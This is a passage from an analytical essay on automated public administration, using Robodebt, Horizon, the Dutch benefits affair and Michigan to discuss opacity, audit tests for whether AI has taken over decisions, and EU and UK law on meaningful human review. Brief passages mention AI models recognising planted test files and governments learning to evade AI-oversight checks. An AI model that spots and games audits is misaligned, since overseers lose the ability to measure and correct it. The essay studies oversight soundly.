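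Robodebt's program also raised debts without an official looking at them. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 76 per cent of the people it had processed. But officials had chosen the averaging rule and knew roughly what would happen. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so most debts would go through unchallenged. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters because the savings depended on people using the website.

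Senior officials also misled the politicians who approved the scheme. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and claimed that the plan needed no new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official, Mark Withnell, had acted corruptly by intentionally misleading another department while the proposal was being prepared. It made a similar finding against Serena Wilson for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the plan.

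Niu reads Robodebt differently, arguing that the algorithm insulated the Cabinet from the effects of its policy and that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed much sooner under the complaints. The first claim overstates the algorithm's role. An official had withheld information from the Cabinet's advisers before the program raised any debts. Once the complaints began, they reached ministers quickly. On 4 January 2017 the acting minister, Christian Porter, asked for a briefing on the scheme before a television interview. Ministers defended the program as their own policy instead of blaming the machine to protect themselves, as politicians sometimes do, and the government attacked the people who complained about it.

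Niu has a better case on the second part. Officials working by hand could not have sent 20,000 letters a week, so they would have done far less damage before somebody stopped them. Automation let a few people carry out a bad decision on a very large scale. That is a real change in power, though it favours whoever sets the rule.

The other two cases support the claim less. The Dutch model influenced which families officials examined, but people decided to stop the benefits and demand the money back. The parliamentary inquiry of December 2020, *Unprecedented Injustice*, also blamed ministers, parliament itself and the administrative courts, which had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. Horizon produced false figures, but managers chose to believe them, prosecutors brought the charges, and judges and juries convicted.

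Investigators were looking for people to hold responsible, so they may have emphasised human choices. But the documents they found, such as the 2014 opinion and the proposal that left out averaging, do not depend on what the investigators were looking for.

### What kept them hidden

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. An organisation may keep its methods secret, outsiders may lack the technical knowledge to understand them, or a machine-learning model may be so complex that even experts with full access cannot follow how it reaches a result.

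Robodebt was hard to recognise mainly because of secrecy, rather than technical complexity. Dividing a year's pay by 26 needs no technical training, but the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Some tribunal members ruled that averaging income this way could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so the department could correct the individual case and keep using the method on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing such decisions where they involve important points of law or policy.

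The department could also end a case before it set an awkward precedent. In November 2016 its lawyers recommended dropping a debt of A$2,495 that a man was challenging at the tribunal's second level. They pointed out that defending the case would cost more than the debt, and that it might raise the question of how the scheme worked. In 2018 an outside law firm told the department in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department, which had commissioned the advice, never had it finalised.

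In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale described how firms use trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements to keep their software from the people it affects. Horizon comes closest to this. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in the system, which sub-postmasters on trial did not get to see. When a group of sub-postmasters sued in the High Court, the Post Office at first resisted handing it over. The log became important evidence that the software had caused shortfalls.

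Horizon also shows how a lack of technical knowledge can make computer evidence hard to challenge. A sub-postmaster who found £5,000 missing could recount the cash but could not inspect the software. Courts in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, so to defend herself she needed evidence that only Fujitsu or the Post Office had, and enough expertise to know what to ask for.

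The people in charge of a scheme can also lack knowledge about it. When Porter asked for his briefing, many of the department's senior specialists were on leave. Its acting head, Barry Jackson, came from property and procurement. He told the minister that the scheme was working as it should, because that was what he had been told. He then asked what legal authority there was for averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, he was told two days later that the policy allowed it and that the legal question was very complex.

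Only the Dutch case involved much of Burrell's third kind of opacity. The risk model learned from past applications and combined many features into one score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that officials who had to check high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores. But parents suffered mainly because of the repayment rule, which was written in plain Dutch. A simpler model would have made the discrimination easier to find, but the repayment rule would have been just as harsh.

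Model complexity therefore did the least to hide these scandals, although it gets most of the attention in debates about AI. A ministry that used a language model would add a good deal of complexity to any existing secrecy and ignorance. Even with access to every file, an investigator could not find the equivalent of "divide by 26" in such a model.

### Do digital states fail more quietly?

Four scandals cannot show whether more automated governments are better at hiding failures. Niu's study of ten democracies, described earlier, addresses this question. A higher score on the United Nations index of online services was associated with a lower chance of a recorded AI incident (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498).

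That estimate is very uncertain because it draws on only ten countries. For a rise of 0.1 on the index, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 percentage points in the chance of an incident to a rise of one. Niu found no clear link with the rate of incidents per million people (coefficient −0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu describes this rate as applying once an incident has become public, but the calculation uses all 80 observations, including years in which a country had no recorded incident. It therefore doesn't isolate what happens after exposure.

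The 80 observations also contain less information than 80 independent ones would. The UN publishes the index only every two years, so a country's score cannot really change every year. Four of the ten countries had an incident either every year or never, so Niu's second model had to leave them out.

Another problem is that the database includes private failures as well as public ones, so a crash involving a car's driver-assistance software counts as much as a wrongful fraud ruling by a state. Niu's theory is about administrations that absorb complaints, and there is no obvious reason why better online tax forms would stop newspapers from reporting a car crash.

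The language of news reports may matter too. In Niu's appendix, after adjusting for population, income and urbanisation, a recorded incident was about 30 percentage points less likely in "coordinated" market economies, where political economists usually place Germany and Japan, than in "liberal" ones, which are mostly English-speaking. The database may pick up more from the English-language press. Constant differences in coverage would not bias the main estimate, because it compares each country only with itself, but coverage that improved faster in some countries than in others would.

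Even a perfect version of the study could not distinguish safe governments from secretive ones. Niu cites Robodebt and the Dutch affair as evidence that a long silence can precede a collapse. Both show that this is possible, but Niu could choose them only because they collapsed. A list chosen this way leaves out highly digital administrations that stayed quiet because their systems worked.

### Why a competent system would stay hidden

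All four systems came to light because they harmed people who then complained. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this "fire-alarm" oversight, in which legislators wait for somebody to report a problem instead of inspecting every office. It works best when victims know they have been harmed. Robodebt sent people letters demanding a definite sum, and some had old payslips that proved it wrong. Sub-postmasters knew that they had not stolen anything.

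Wrong rulings are less likely to expose a system as it improves. In Michigan, 93 per cent of the 22,427 rulings in the first review were wrong. If 93 per cent had been right, about 1,570 would still have been mistaken, or roughly 70 a month. Each of those people might have complained just as loudly, but a judge or journalist who looked into a handful of cases would usually have found real fraud. The state auditor might also have seen nothing unusual in the appeals, whereas in fact only 8 per cent of the fraud findings survived appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

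Had the software made fewer mistakes, the public would have been less likely to find out that nobody was checking its rulings, even though it would have had the same power. The failures that expose a system show how badly it works, which is a poor guide to how much it decides.

Automated policymaking is even harder to detect, because people don't receive wrong bills from a general rule. If the agriculture minister signs a fertiliser limit that an AI system effectively chose, farmers may well protest that it is too strict and anglers that it is too loose, but they would be arguing about the limit itself, which the minister could defend with good studies. Robodebt's victims led investigators to the method because the debts made no sense, whereas a sensible fertiliser limit would not give people that reason to ask who chose it.

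People sometimes reveal an automated decision that harmed nobody. After his ordinance had passed, Ramiro Rosário, the councillor in Porto Alegre, announced that ChatGPT had written it. A government that is proud of an efficient system may also want to advertise it, and suppliers like to name their customers. But Rosário was talking about one law on water meters, which he had wanted anyway. A minister who had let a system decide most of her rules would have much less to gain from saying so.

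## Which tests could show that power has moved?

A system that makes few mistakes is unlikely to cause a scandal, so anyone who wants to know whether it has taken over a department's decisions has to investigate. At least six tests are possible, and researchers have come close to running several of them, mostly on risk scores in courts and child protection.

### When the official and the system disagree

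An auditor can't tell much about who is in charge from how often an official agrees with an AI system, so the auditor needs to know what the official would have decided alone. The auditor can save the system's recommendation in every file but hide it from the official in half of them, chosen at random. If the system is effectively in charge, the official will often depart from its recommendation when she can't see it and hardly ever when she can.

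*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares a judge's decisions with and without risk scores, using a trial in Dane County in which the judge saw the scores in only some cases. Each score came with a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the person on a signature. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 75.5 per cent when the judge had.

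The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about three-quarters of the cases with a visible score, but the judge would have reached most of those decisions anyway, so the agreement rate alone overstates the score's influence. In every 100 cases, the judge would have disagreed with about 30 recommendations with the score hidden and 24 or 25 with it visible. Showing the score therefore changed the judge's decision in a little under a fifth of the cases where the two would have disagreed, assuming that it never pushed the judge away from the recommendation. The margin of error is wide, from about 6 to 32 per cent, but a system that really decided cases would change the judge's decision in nearly all of those disagreements.

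A system's recommendation may also prevail because there were better reasons for it. That explanation seems weak in Dane County, because seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but the trial covered only one judge. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a similar trial in Utah in which the researchers obtained all the material the judges had, including the police affidavits. This makes it easier to check whether a judge who followed the score had other grounds for the decision.

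Hiding the system's ranking from the agriculture minister would be much cheaper than hiding its whole draft, which would mean paying somebody to write another. The auditor could list the three fertiliser limits in random order in half of her files, leave the ranking in the other half, and compare how often she picks the system's top-ranked limit in each. The comparison works best soon after an office starts using a system, because an official who has read its drafts for ten years may have learned to rank options as it does, and would then choose the same one even without seeing the ranking.

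### After a change of government

An election can replace the minister and leave the software in place. Suppose the old minister favoured farmers and the new one has promised stricter limits. If the new rules still match the system's recommendations rather than that promise, the new minister may have gained the office without effective authority.

Policy may continue after an election for other reasons, as the dispute about Obama's security policy showed. The new minister may have seen better evidence or run out of money. The auditor therefore needs to compare the results with earlier elections and with departments that don't use the system. Suppose new ministers used to change 40 per cent of inherited technical rules within two years and now change 15 per cent, while the rate in departments without the system has stayed at 40 per cent. There would then be good reason to suspect that the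 system caused the drop, though other causes would still be possible.

A sharp change in policy can mislead too. If the new minister's staff adjust the system, its recommendations and the rules will change together. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) formally models a worse case. Governments add stable criteria and repeatable checks to make AI decisions easier to supervise, but a later government can study those checks from the inside and learn how to get round them. Politicians would then be using the system for their own ends, even if its paperwork looked impartial.

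Weingast and Moran applied this method to a human agency, using turnover in a Senate subcommittee to study the Federal Trade Commission. It will take longer with language models, because few ministries can have used one under two governments yet. Suppliers also replace their models much more often than governments change, but a ministry that kept the old version could at least run the new minister's files through it to see how much of any change in decisions came from the software.

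### Planted errors

An auditor can also plant wrong recommendations among those a department reviews and count how many it catches. Suppose two departments each reject 20 of 1,000 ordinary recommendations, and an auditor then gives each department 50 wrong ones.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommendations rejected | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
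| Share caught | 90% | 10% |
| 95% interval | 79–96% | 4–21% |

Each interval gives the range of underlying catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. The two intervals are far apart, so luck is a very poor explanation for the difference between departments that had looked identical. Fifty files would not be enough to distinguish every pair of departments. If one caught 30 and the other 25, the intervals would overlap, at about 46–72 and 37–63 per cent, and the auditor would need a bigger test.

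The result also changes how to interpret each department's 20 ordinary rejections. If Department A catches 90 per cent of errors and all its rejections were correct, about 22 of its 1,000 drafts were wrong. The same calculation for Department B gives 200, which is hard to believe if both use the same system for similar work. Department B more likely received about 22 bad drafts too, caught two of them, and rejected 18 sound ones for other reasons.

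All this depends on the planted errors resembling real ones, which is hard to arrange. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too easy, so he made harder errors, partly by deleting text such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. A ministry would also need several kinds of error, such as a wrong figure, a missing study, and the omission of an exemption the minister had promised to small farms. If officials caught every wrong figure but missed every dropped promise, the system would be deciding policy even though they were checking its drafts.

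Allegheny County ran a version of this test by accident when a fault gave its call workers some wrong risk scores. Figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues show that the workers did not simply follow the scores, since they treated wrongly scored cases differently from others with similar displayed scores. Where a high score made an investigation "mandatory" unless a supervisor agreed otherwise, they investigated 66 per cent of all cases, but only 57 per cent of those that should not have scored so high. Among cases with a middling score, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those the fault had scored too low, and around 30 per cent of the others.

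The 57 per cent can't be read as a failure rate, though, because a family with a wrongly high score might still have needed a visit given what the caller had said.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think a deliberate trial of this kind would be unethical, and in child protection that is hard to dispute, because a planted low score could leave a child in danger. Planting errors in draft regulations is less risky, because months may pass between a minister's signature and the first effect on a farm. A small team could keep a list of the planted errors and withdraw each one before publication. The department could also use closed cases, or tell staff that tests will happen without telling them when. Airports have long run similar tests, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener that it was a test. Even so, a minister who learns that her officials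 gave her a false study may stop trusting the genuine ones.

If staff can tell which files were planted, the test measures how carefully they work when they think someone is watching. Fifty bad drafts in a few weeks would make them suspicious, so the auditor can spread the drafts over a year and add decoys that look odd but are correct. If a department rejects the decoys as often as the bad drafts, its staff have learned to recognise planted files.

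The software may spot them too. Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and an assistant that compares a draft with its own earlier version could warn the official that somebody has altered it. A second AI system of this sort might explain Department A's 45 catches. The minister's rules would then be safer, but the auditor would have learned very little about the officials.

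### Working without the system

A department could test this by switching the system off for a month. If the work only slows down, the system was saving labour. If nobody can write a fertiliser rule, the minister can no longer take the task back in practice. If the rules come out on time but different, perhaps more favourable to anglers, that would suggest the system had been influencing their content.

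A difference in outcomes with and without an AI tool does not prove that the tool was making the decisions, because a tool can improve decisions that people still make. In an American child protection trial, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) randomly gave teams of social workers access to a risk score in some of 4,681 cases. Children in the group with the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of cases overall. The score clearly affected what the teams did, but they cannot have been following it mechanically, because they did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

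Those social workers, like the call workers in Allegheny, were also used to working without the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after a tool arrives would do as well, and a switch-off test run some years after the tool's arrival would need to check this. The best-known result comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the system arrived and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall, but its size is a good reason to repeat the check elsewhere.

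Departments could easily cheat on a test that switches the AI system off for a month, because officials who know when it will return can leave the difficult files until then. A month is also too short to reveal much about rules that take a year to write. And a ministry would probably struggle for a month without email too, so struggling without the AI system would not show that the system governs.

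### Asking for reasons

An auditor could take the draft away and ask the official why the limit is 170 kilograms a hectare and not 150. She would have to name the strongest evidence against that limit and say what would have changed her mind. Some questions should cover facts that are in the studies but not in the system's summary. If she can only repeat the summary, she probably just approved the draft.

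A fluent answer is limited evidence that the speaker made the decision, because people are good at explaining choices they never made. In a 2005 experiment, the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most of the switches went unnoticed, and people explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. A minister might defend the figure of 170 just as sincerely without having chosen it. A poor explanation can also mislead, since an experienced inspector may judge a farm well but explain the judgement badly.

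Notes made during a decision are better evidence than an interview afterwards. Grimon and Mills had such notes, because each team typed up its discussion as it happened. When teams had the score, they appear to have talked more about things it did not capture, such as family structure and how a family's circumstances had changed. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if they were just ratifying the score. A minister's office could keep similar notes, provided that staff wrote them without using a chatbot.

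### Reading what the system left out

The last of the six tests concerns the documents that never reached the minister. Niu proposes that each important output come with a record of the documents the model read, those the search found but ranked too low, and the passages cut for length. Each exclusion would have a short code for the reason, such as age or repetition.

With this record, specialists could read some of the rejected studies and mark any that might have changed the decision. Every search leaves things out, so one missing study means little. A pattern would be stronger evidence, for instance if studies of winter spreading repeatedly fell just below the cut-off. The strongest evidence would be the minister choosing differently after the file was rerun with those studies included.

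Random sampling is a weak way to find relevant documents that the search wrongly rejected. If the search rejected 3,000 documents and five of them mattered, a specialist who read 100 of the rejected documents at random would miss all five about 84 per cent of the time. She would do better to list, before seeing the file, ten studies that any competent review should include, and then check which of them are there. Neither method helps with a document that was never in the collection.

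Published work covers only parts of this test. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) illustrates, in an exploratory experiment with one model and one task, that human oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends to reviewers. It did not test how well the reviewers would do. Omissions deserve their own test. Litvak planted 100 errors, and the seven that every AI reviewer missed were all deletions.

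### Measuring a whole society

No auditor could run six tests in each of a country's thousands of offices. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching a few political indicators instead: how complex legislation is, what role AI plays in legal processes, policymaking and the security services, and whether traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. They list these as ideas to develop and give no formulas or thresholds.

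The complexity of laws is easier to measure than the other signs, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Tax codes were hard to understand long before language models existed, and a ministry could use AI to write shorter, clearer laws that no politician had thought about.

In an early attempt to measure AI's part in official writing, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran more than 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. In 2021 it flagged almost nothing. By early 2026 it flagged on average 7 per cent of the text in the Chinese sources and 5 per cent in the American ones, with wide margins of error, and four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. In China the signal was strong at the internet regulator, which writes rules for AI. In the United States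 it appeared in a military journal and research news, but not in the White House science office's releases or the sampled Federal Register documents.

The method is cheap, and outsiders can repeat it every month without a government's permission. However, Pangram helped to fund the study, and few outsiders have checked its detector's accuracy in Chinese. The larger problem is that the detector measures only drafting. It might flag a policy that an official worked out herself and had AI polish, but it would miss a rule that a minister wrote by hand after choosing from a system's ranked list.

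*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gets closer to the moment of decision by studying conversations with AI assistants on a large scale. Some users treated the assistant as an authority, or asked it to write scripts for value-laden personal decisions and appeared to use them word for word. Signs of potential disempowerment became more common over time in the user feedback data, but the study could not determine why. Because the users were private individuals, the same analysis of ministers' chats, though far harder to get permission for, would be much more informative about whether power has moved.

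Asking citizens whether they feel in control is simpler, but their answers can reflect something they have just read, whether or not any power has moved. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* reports experiments in which hearing about efficiency gains raised people's trust in government, but AI in public administration also left them feeling that they had lost democratic control.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition, and that people may not detect it before they have ceded authority. It suggests following the same institutions over many years. Someone would have to start recording now, while there is still an earlier state to compare with.

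### Who gets their way?

Political scientists have already tried to measure whether democratic mechanisms affect outcomes. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and among the richest tenth, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

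In "Testing Theories of American Politics", middle-income support made almost no difference to whether a proposal was adopted once the views of rich Americans and organised interest groups were taken into account. A proposal that a fifth of rich Americans supported had about an 18 per cent chance of adoption, while one that four-fifths of them supported had about a 45 per cent chance. Interest groups also affected which proposals were adopted. Newspapers summed up the study by calling the United States an oligarchy.

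Critics pointed out that the two income groups rarely disagree. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the data and found that majorities of both groups agreed in about 90 per cent of cases. In the remaining 185, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle-income group 47 per cent. With so few cases, the true figure for the rich could be anywhere from about 46 to 60 per cent, so this count can't show that they win more often.

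Counting majorities throws information away. If 51 per cent of one group and 49 per cent of the other support a policy, the groups are counted as disagreeing, but if 55 per cent and 90 per cent support it, they are counted as agreeing. Gilens and Page preserved this information by using the full percentages, but their result then depended on a statistical model that had to separate two closely related sets of opinions. They also argued that people who get what they want only when the rich happen to want it too have little power of their own. This is a fair point, and it applies equally to a minister who agrees with her AI system 98 per cent of the time.

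An equivalent study of AI would need a long list of proposals, including ones that failed. For each proposal, researchers would need to know what the system recommended before any politician had stated a view, what ministers, voters and interest groups wanted, and whether the proposal passed. They could run the system 100 times on each proposal and treat the share of runs in favour as its level of support. Because most proposals fail, a system that usually advised against change would look powerful even if it had no influence, so researchers would have to correct for this.

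The main obstacle is sample size. Researchers would need roughly 200 disagreements between ministers and an AI system to tell whether the system wins 60 per cent of them or half. If ministers and the system disagree on 2 per cent of matters, that means about 10,000 decisions. A minister who signs 50 rules a year would take two centuries to make that many, so the study would have to pool many ministries, and would then miss the one where power had moved. Governments also keep most recommendations private, so outsiders could not start collecting the data today.

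### What counts as being in control?

These tests and indicators measure different things, partly because writers on AI seldom say what they mean by control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and then to achieve them reliably. They say whoever is in control needs four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls requisite variety; and people or systems working for them whose goals fit theirs well enough.

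These tests check different things. A change of government shows whether politicians can still reset the goals. Planted errors and missing documents show whether the department can tell when its information is wrong or incomplete. A month without the system shows whether the department can still do the work itself, and cases of disagreement show whether the system's aims fit the minister's. A department could pass one of these tests and fail another.

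The condition about foregone conclusions is also useful, because a minister who asks only for what the system was about to propose will achieve every goal she sets but control nothing. Chin and colleagues add that control is relative to a person and a level, so she may lose control of a rule's wording but still control whether her rivers get cleaner. They also point out that people can lose control without AI gaining it. If a ministry's systems worked against each other and produced rules that no person or system was aiming for, a search for a new ruler would not find one.

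Control in this sense still differs from effective authority. A minister might want clean rivers, be free to change her mind at any time, and get them from an AI system that makes every choice along the way. She has a good claim to be in control under the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. But the system set the pollution limit, chose the exemptions and decided which farmers paid, and farmers and anglers would have wanted to argue about those decisions.

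### When the testers use AI too

Most of these tests require people to read a great deal. AI can do this reading cheaply, and Litvak paid about 30 cents a paper for his best AI reviewer. But an auditor who relies on AI, a possibility Kulveit and colleagues raise, has to check that AI's work, perhaps with another system that also needs checking.

Research on the subject has already begun to rely on AI. Litvak planned his test with Claude's help and used a language model to judge whether each reviewer had found the planted errors. He spot-checked its verdicts and says he is somewhat uneasy about not having checked everything by hand. Grimon and Mills used machine learning to analyse the social workers' notes, and Atkinson and O'Bryan used an AI system to detect text written by other AI systems.

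Using several AI systems as checkers can help, because different systems miss different errors. The best of the eleven systems Litvak ranked caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all eleven together caught 93. But adding more reviewers helps only up to a point. If the systems had missed errors independently of one another, the chance of all eleven missing any given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and none should have escaped them all, but seven did. Some errors are harder to catch than others, and a twelfth system of the same kind might well miss them too. Litvak ran the models between March and June 2026, so newer ones may do better, but someone would have to test that using known errors.

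His best reviewer caught 71 errors in the ten papers, but it made 512 comments to do so. He did not check how many of the other comments were right. An official who received 50 comments on every draft would soon want another program to select which ones to read.

The question of who audits the auditors is an old one, and people usually settle for a practical answer. An opposition party has a strong incentive to find faults that the government's auditors missed, and river water can be sampled without relying on a language model. A planted-error test also takes far less human work than a full review. At two hours per draft, a specialist can write 50 wrong drafts in 100 hours, and she can keep the list of answers on paper, where the system cannot read it. But she must know enough about river chemistry to write errors that matter, and to be sure they are errors without asking the system.

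## Can law secure a real human decision?

A department can refuse to let an auditor plant errors in its files. Legislators can go further and require a person to make certain decisions, and courts must then judge whether anyone really did. European judges have the most practice at judging whether a person made a decision or just signed off on it, mainly from disputes about loans, phone contracts and taxi drivers.

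### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

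The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid by having somebody sign the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA scores people by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. When she asked what it knew about her, it told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

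The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint. On appeal, a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It also saw a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

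The judges therefore focused on whoever supplied the decisive advice rather than on the formal decision-maker. But Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The judgment sets no threshold, so it is unclear how it would apply if banks refused only 70 per cent of people with low scores.

The finding also covered only how often the bank's decisions matched the score, which cannot distinguish a clerk who studies each file from one who signs blindly. The CJEU did not need to tell them apart, because Article 22 exists to protect the applicant. If a low score nearly always means refusal, she needs to know how SCHUFA calculated it, however carefully the clerk read her file. The Polish job-centre profiles, which clerks almost never changed, would probably have counted as decisions by the same reasoning.

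In February 2025 the CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the check had actually used her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

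Unlike companies, governments can create an exception for themselves by passing a law that authorises their own automated decisions. Germany's automatic tax assessments rely on such a law. The CJEU requires these laws to include safeguards and comply with the rest of the GDPR.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, both read the proposal as an attempt to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Both organisations campaigned against it, but the draft supports their reading, because it would have let a company treat full automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the decision.

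Member states seem to have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that a compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note for negotiators, lists 17 simplification measures, none about automated decisions. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, and the summary in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, mentions no change to Article 22.

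The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). Article 22 therefore remained as it was in the SCHUFA case, though the negotiations could still change it.

### What makes involvement meaningful

European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 on what a human reviewer must do. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies a program's output without influencing it does not count as a human reviewer.

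Dutch judges took a similar view in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that this review was little more than a symbolic act, so Article 22 applied. Uber had to show that its reviewers had made a difference, and it couldn't. Putting the burden of proof on the organisation matters because a driver cannot find out how long somebody in another country spent on his file.

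Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This wording captures the difference between deciding and ratifying better than the EU's does. Anyone applying the rule must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

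However, the British Act requires less once a decision counts as automated. It generally permits such decisions, with tighter limits on those based on sensitive data such as health or religion. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. A minister can also make regulations, with parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement. A government that wanted to automate more of its work could use this power to lower the standard for its own reviewers.

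### The AI Act and its later dates

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

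Article 14 requires that a person *can* override the system, but a department could comply even if nobody ever did. Being aware of automation bias also won't help overseers who have no time to check. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but each may assume that the other has looked carefully.

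Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării* lists education, employment, migration, asylum and border control among the high-risk fields. The Act's list also includes public benefits, policing and the courts, so it covers a risk score for benefit fraud or asylum claims. It does not include drafting regulations, sorting consultation replies or advising a cabinet. The agriculture minister's system would therefore fall outside the oversight duty, even if it set every fertiliser limit in the country.

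The AI Act's definition of AI also leaves out programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging. A system in a high-risk field can also be exempt from the duty if it only performs a preparatory task and does not profile anyone. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU refused to treat a credit score as mere preparation because the lender's decision depended so heavily on it. Under the AI Act, however, the developer is the first to judge whether its own product is exempt, before anyone knows how much officials will rely on it.

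The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the new dates by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the amending law's adoption to 29 June 2026. Most of the public uses now have until 2 December 2027, while AI in products such as lifts and toys has until 2 August 2028. Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line. The original Act set that date, and Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* gives the same one in its account of the Commission's proposal.

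| Rule | What it covers | What people must be able to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person | Have a human decide, unless an exception applies | In force, under negotiation |
| British Act of 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Comment, contest and get human intervention | Law since 2025 |
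| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems in listed fields and products | Understand, override and stop the system | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

### A minister who has not read the file

A fertiliser limit applies to every farmer rather than to a named person, so none of the three rules requires the minister to think about it. Older law about officials comes closer to requiring this, and one of its leading cases involves an agriculture minister.

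In 1936 the US Supreme Court considered an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that set maximum charges for livestock agents in Kansas City. The agents alleged that he had signed it without hearing or reading the evidence. The court ruled in *Morgan v. United States* that "the one who decides must hear", although other officials could sift and analyse the evidence for him. Lawyers later questioned the Secretary, Henry Wallace, under oath about how he had studied the record. In 1941 the court said this questioning should never have taken place, because judges should not probe an official's mental processes.

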